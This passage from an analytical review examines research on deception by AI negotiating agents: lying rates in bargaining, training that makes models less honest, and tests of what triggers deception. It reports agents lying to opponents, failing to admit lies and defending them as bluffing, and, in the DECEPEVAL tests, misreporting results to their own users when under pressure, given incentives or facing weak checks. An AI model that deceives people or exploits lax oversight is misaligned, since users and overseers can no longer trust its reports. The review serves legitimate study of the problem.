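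*Used Car Salesbots?* suggests that the informed agents' claims were not believable enough to move the price, and that these agents gave way to the uninformed agents' extreme opening offers. The experiment cannot show that honesty would have earned more, because no informed agent was told to be honest. It also cannot show whether the less honest models bargain better, because each model played only against itself, so its average profit was bound to be close to half the available gain.

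Zhu and colleagues had different models negotiate with each other and found that lying was associated with slightly better results. Across 3,270 deals over several issues, they compared each side's share of the gain with how much more or less it had lied than its opponent. An increase of one standard deviation in that difference was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the gain, or about 75 cents in a sale that creates $40 of gain. The calculation excludes failed negotiations, so it would miss any deals that lying destroyed. It also cannot show whether lies won the extra share or whether agents that bargained aggressively both lied and demanded more.

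Comparing whole models gives no clearer answer. GPT-5 took the largest average share, 58%, with 23 lies per 100 messages. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro each took about 55%, though Gemini 3 Pro lied more than twice as often.

Ying and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*. Their agents took part in a bidding session, wrote down what they had learned and rewrote their own instructions once. Win rates rose from 0–12% to 20–56%, and the share of turns containing a falsehood rose for every model. When GPT-5's original instructions didn't mention deception, its share rose from 64% to 78%.

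The rise in win rates is hard to interpret. If a client always picks one of two bidders, their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the tests with several rounds of debate. In the single-pitch tests that supplied the "before" figures, no model won more than 12% of the time as the first bidder or 8% as the second, and Ying and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other contracts. Even after the revision, most win rates were below the 50% expected of evenly matched bidders. The deception figures for single pitches are also inconsistent. When an agent speaks only once per session, the percentage of sessions with a falsehood should equal the percentage of turns with one, but the published figures for Qwen are 88% and 52%.

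A smaller test used three models and ten scenarios. Some agents were advised to win at all costs, and others not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. Both kinds of advice could produce high win rates, with 90% for Kimi K2 when told to deceive and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when told to be honest. The success of the agents told to be honest is not evidence that honesty wins, because they still made false claims. The auditor counted more than five per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 from agents that had received no such advice, though the false claims from Gemini and Kimi were concentrated in fewer turns.

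Ying and colleagues also found that deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios. Agents running on Gemini or Qwen that had learned to deceive in one scenario won all nine others, while the honesty-guided Qwen agent won six (67%). In these scenarios, the client could not check anything and would never hire the bidder again. Those conditions favour deception more than a market where clients can check the work and hire again, such as a neighbourhood builder's.

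Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale researchers studied which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain, and why. The notice, dated 5 December, does not name the models or mention deception.

### What training does to honesty

Reward training gives better evidence of a link between profit and dishonesty, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a reward equal to its share of the available gain, or zero if the talks failed. The reward did not depend on honesty.

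Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gain, or 54 cents in the rice example, and lowered the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72 points. With one of the methods, the trained seller raised the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer was losing money by agreeing.

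When researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour, the seller became less honest, and more negotiations failed. The total gain to both sides fell by up to 14% of what was available.

The honesty scores may overstate how much the agents' language changed. In a published pair of conversations, the original and trained models wrote nearly identical pleasantries, but the trained model named tougher prices. The judge saw those prices as well as the messages. A seller can ask for more without saying anything false, so if the judge marked some of that as dishonesty, the true drop in honesty would be smaller. The training also involved only one small model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

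Designers may also be able to reduce deception by rewarding honesty as well as success. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model over whole conversations to mislead its listeners less, and reported 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. Their result doesn't show what an honest agent would lose when it bargains with dishonest ones. Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that the loss depends on whether the agent's partners remember and punish broken promises.

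Asking an agent whether it has deceived someone is less reliable. In Ying and colleagues' tests, agents admitted all their deceptive turns when they had received neutral or honest advice. After advice to deceive, Gemini and Qwen failed to admit about 30% of theirs. In their reflections, agents also sometimes defended the lies, much as Albert Carr defended bluffing in business. Kimi called its misleading claims about its alternatives "bluffing" and described this as standard practice in competitive bargaining.

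### Rewards, pressure and weak oversight

The bargaining tests show that agents deceive, but they vary too many things at once to show what sets it off. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, isolated four possible triggers in other kinds of work. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks in which an agent had to use tools, write code or manage a long project. The two versions of a task had the same facts, but one added a trigger:

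- **Pressure:** a threat, such as replacement if the agent misses a deadline.
- **Incentive:** a reward or a competitive advantage for success.
- **Opportunity:** weak checks, such as a reviewer who only counts attachments.
- **Conflict:** a demand that clashes with accurate reporting.

An agent counted as deceptive if it misrepresented facts it had seen, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file after an error message said the file did not exist. In the tasks with tools, the average deception rate across nine models was about 10% without a trigger and 51% with one. Incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the least in seven.

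A model that was honest under ordinary conditions could still deceive when the task included a trigger. In long projects, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the versions without a trigger and nearly 100% of those with one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate with a trigger, at 48%, compared with 1.5% without one. The tests included some of the strongest models released in 2026, so greater ability has not eliminated this deception.

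Adding triggers sometimes reduced deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tool tasks with an incentive alone, but in only 19.3% with all four triggers, because it openly refused far more often. Xu and colleagues think the combined triggers made the invitation to deceive obvious. An ordinary sales commission may be riskier than several triggers together, because it looks like part of the job.

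Several of these conditions arise naturally in bargaining. An agent selling a bicycle has a reason to want a high price, and the buyer can't check the lowest price the owner would accept. But the agents in these tasks mostly misled the people they worked for, while a bargaining agent usually misleads the other side. A model might be willing to deceive a customer's opponent but still report honestly to the customer, or the reverse, and these tasks can't show which.

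### Why these rates cannot be compared with the Diplomacy players'

Human players marked about 5% of their own messages as lies in the University of Maryland's Diplomacy games. That rate is not directly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 40%, because the two figures count different things and different judges produced them.

| Study | What the figure counts | Who decided | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
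| Peskov and colleagues | messages marked as lies | the sender | none needed |
| Zhu and colleagues | lies per message | GPT-5 | correlation of 0.76 with annotators' counts in 96 transcripts |
| *Used Car Salesbots?* | honesty from 0 to 4 | GPT-5.2 | none described with the method |
| Ying and colleagues | sessions with a false claim | GPT-4o | kappa of 0.86 for single turns in 50 sessions |
| Xu and colleagues | tasks with any deception | Claude Fable 5 | 97% agreement on 100 cases |

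A deception rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If each of an agent's messages has an independent 5% chance of containing a lie, about 26% of its six-message conversations will contain at least one, as will about 95% of its 60-message conversations.

These judges know the private facts, which gives them an advantage over the language models that did badly as lie detectors in other research. They mostly agree well with people, but this doesn't establish the correct rate of lying, because GPT-5's counts could correlate perfectly with the annotators' and still be twice as high. Zhu and colleagues had eight language models judge the same negotiations, and the models agreed only weakly on lies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. Claude Opus 4.5's counts had a correlation of only 0.25 with the annotators'. Judges from the GPT family counted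 about six more lies per 100 messages for GPT models than other judges' counts would suggest, though excluding judges from the same family as the model being judged barely changed the ranking.

People and AI judges also differ in what they count as deception. A Diplomacy player may not mark a routine bluff or a misleading truth as deceptive, while GPT-5 would count any false statement of a limit.

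The conversations also differ. Diplomacy players spend weeks with the same opponents and send many greetings, jokes and reports about third parties, in which they have little reason to lie. An agent with six rounds to agree on a price talks almost entirely about its limits and alternatives, and people also overstated their limits in the Game of Nines.

A fair comparison of how often people and models lie would put both in the same negotiation and have the same judge read both sides. Zhu and colleagues came close by having business students complete 144 recorded negotiations with GPT-5. The model took 60% of the gain in a property sale and 46% in a job negotiation, which was not significantly different from an even split. But they compared lie rates only in the models' negotiations with each other. Running the lie judge on the students' side of the negotiations with GPT-5 would give a human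 rate for the same task, although people may lie more or less to a machine than to each other.
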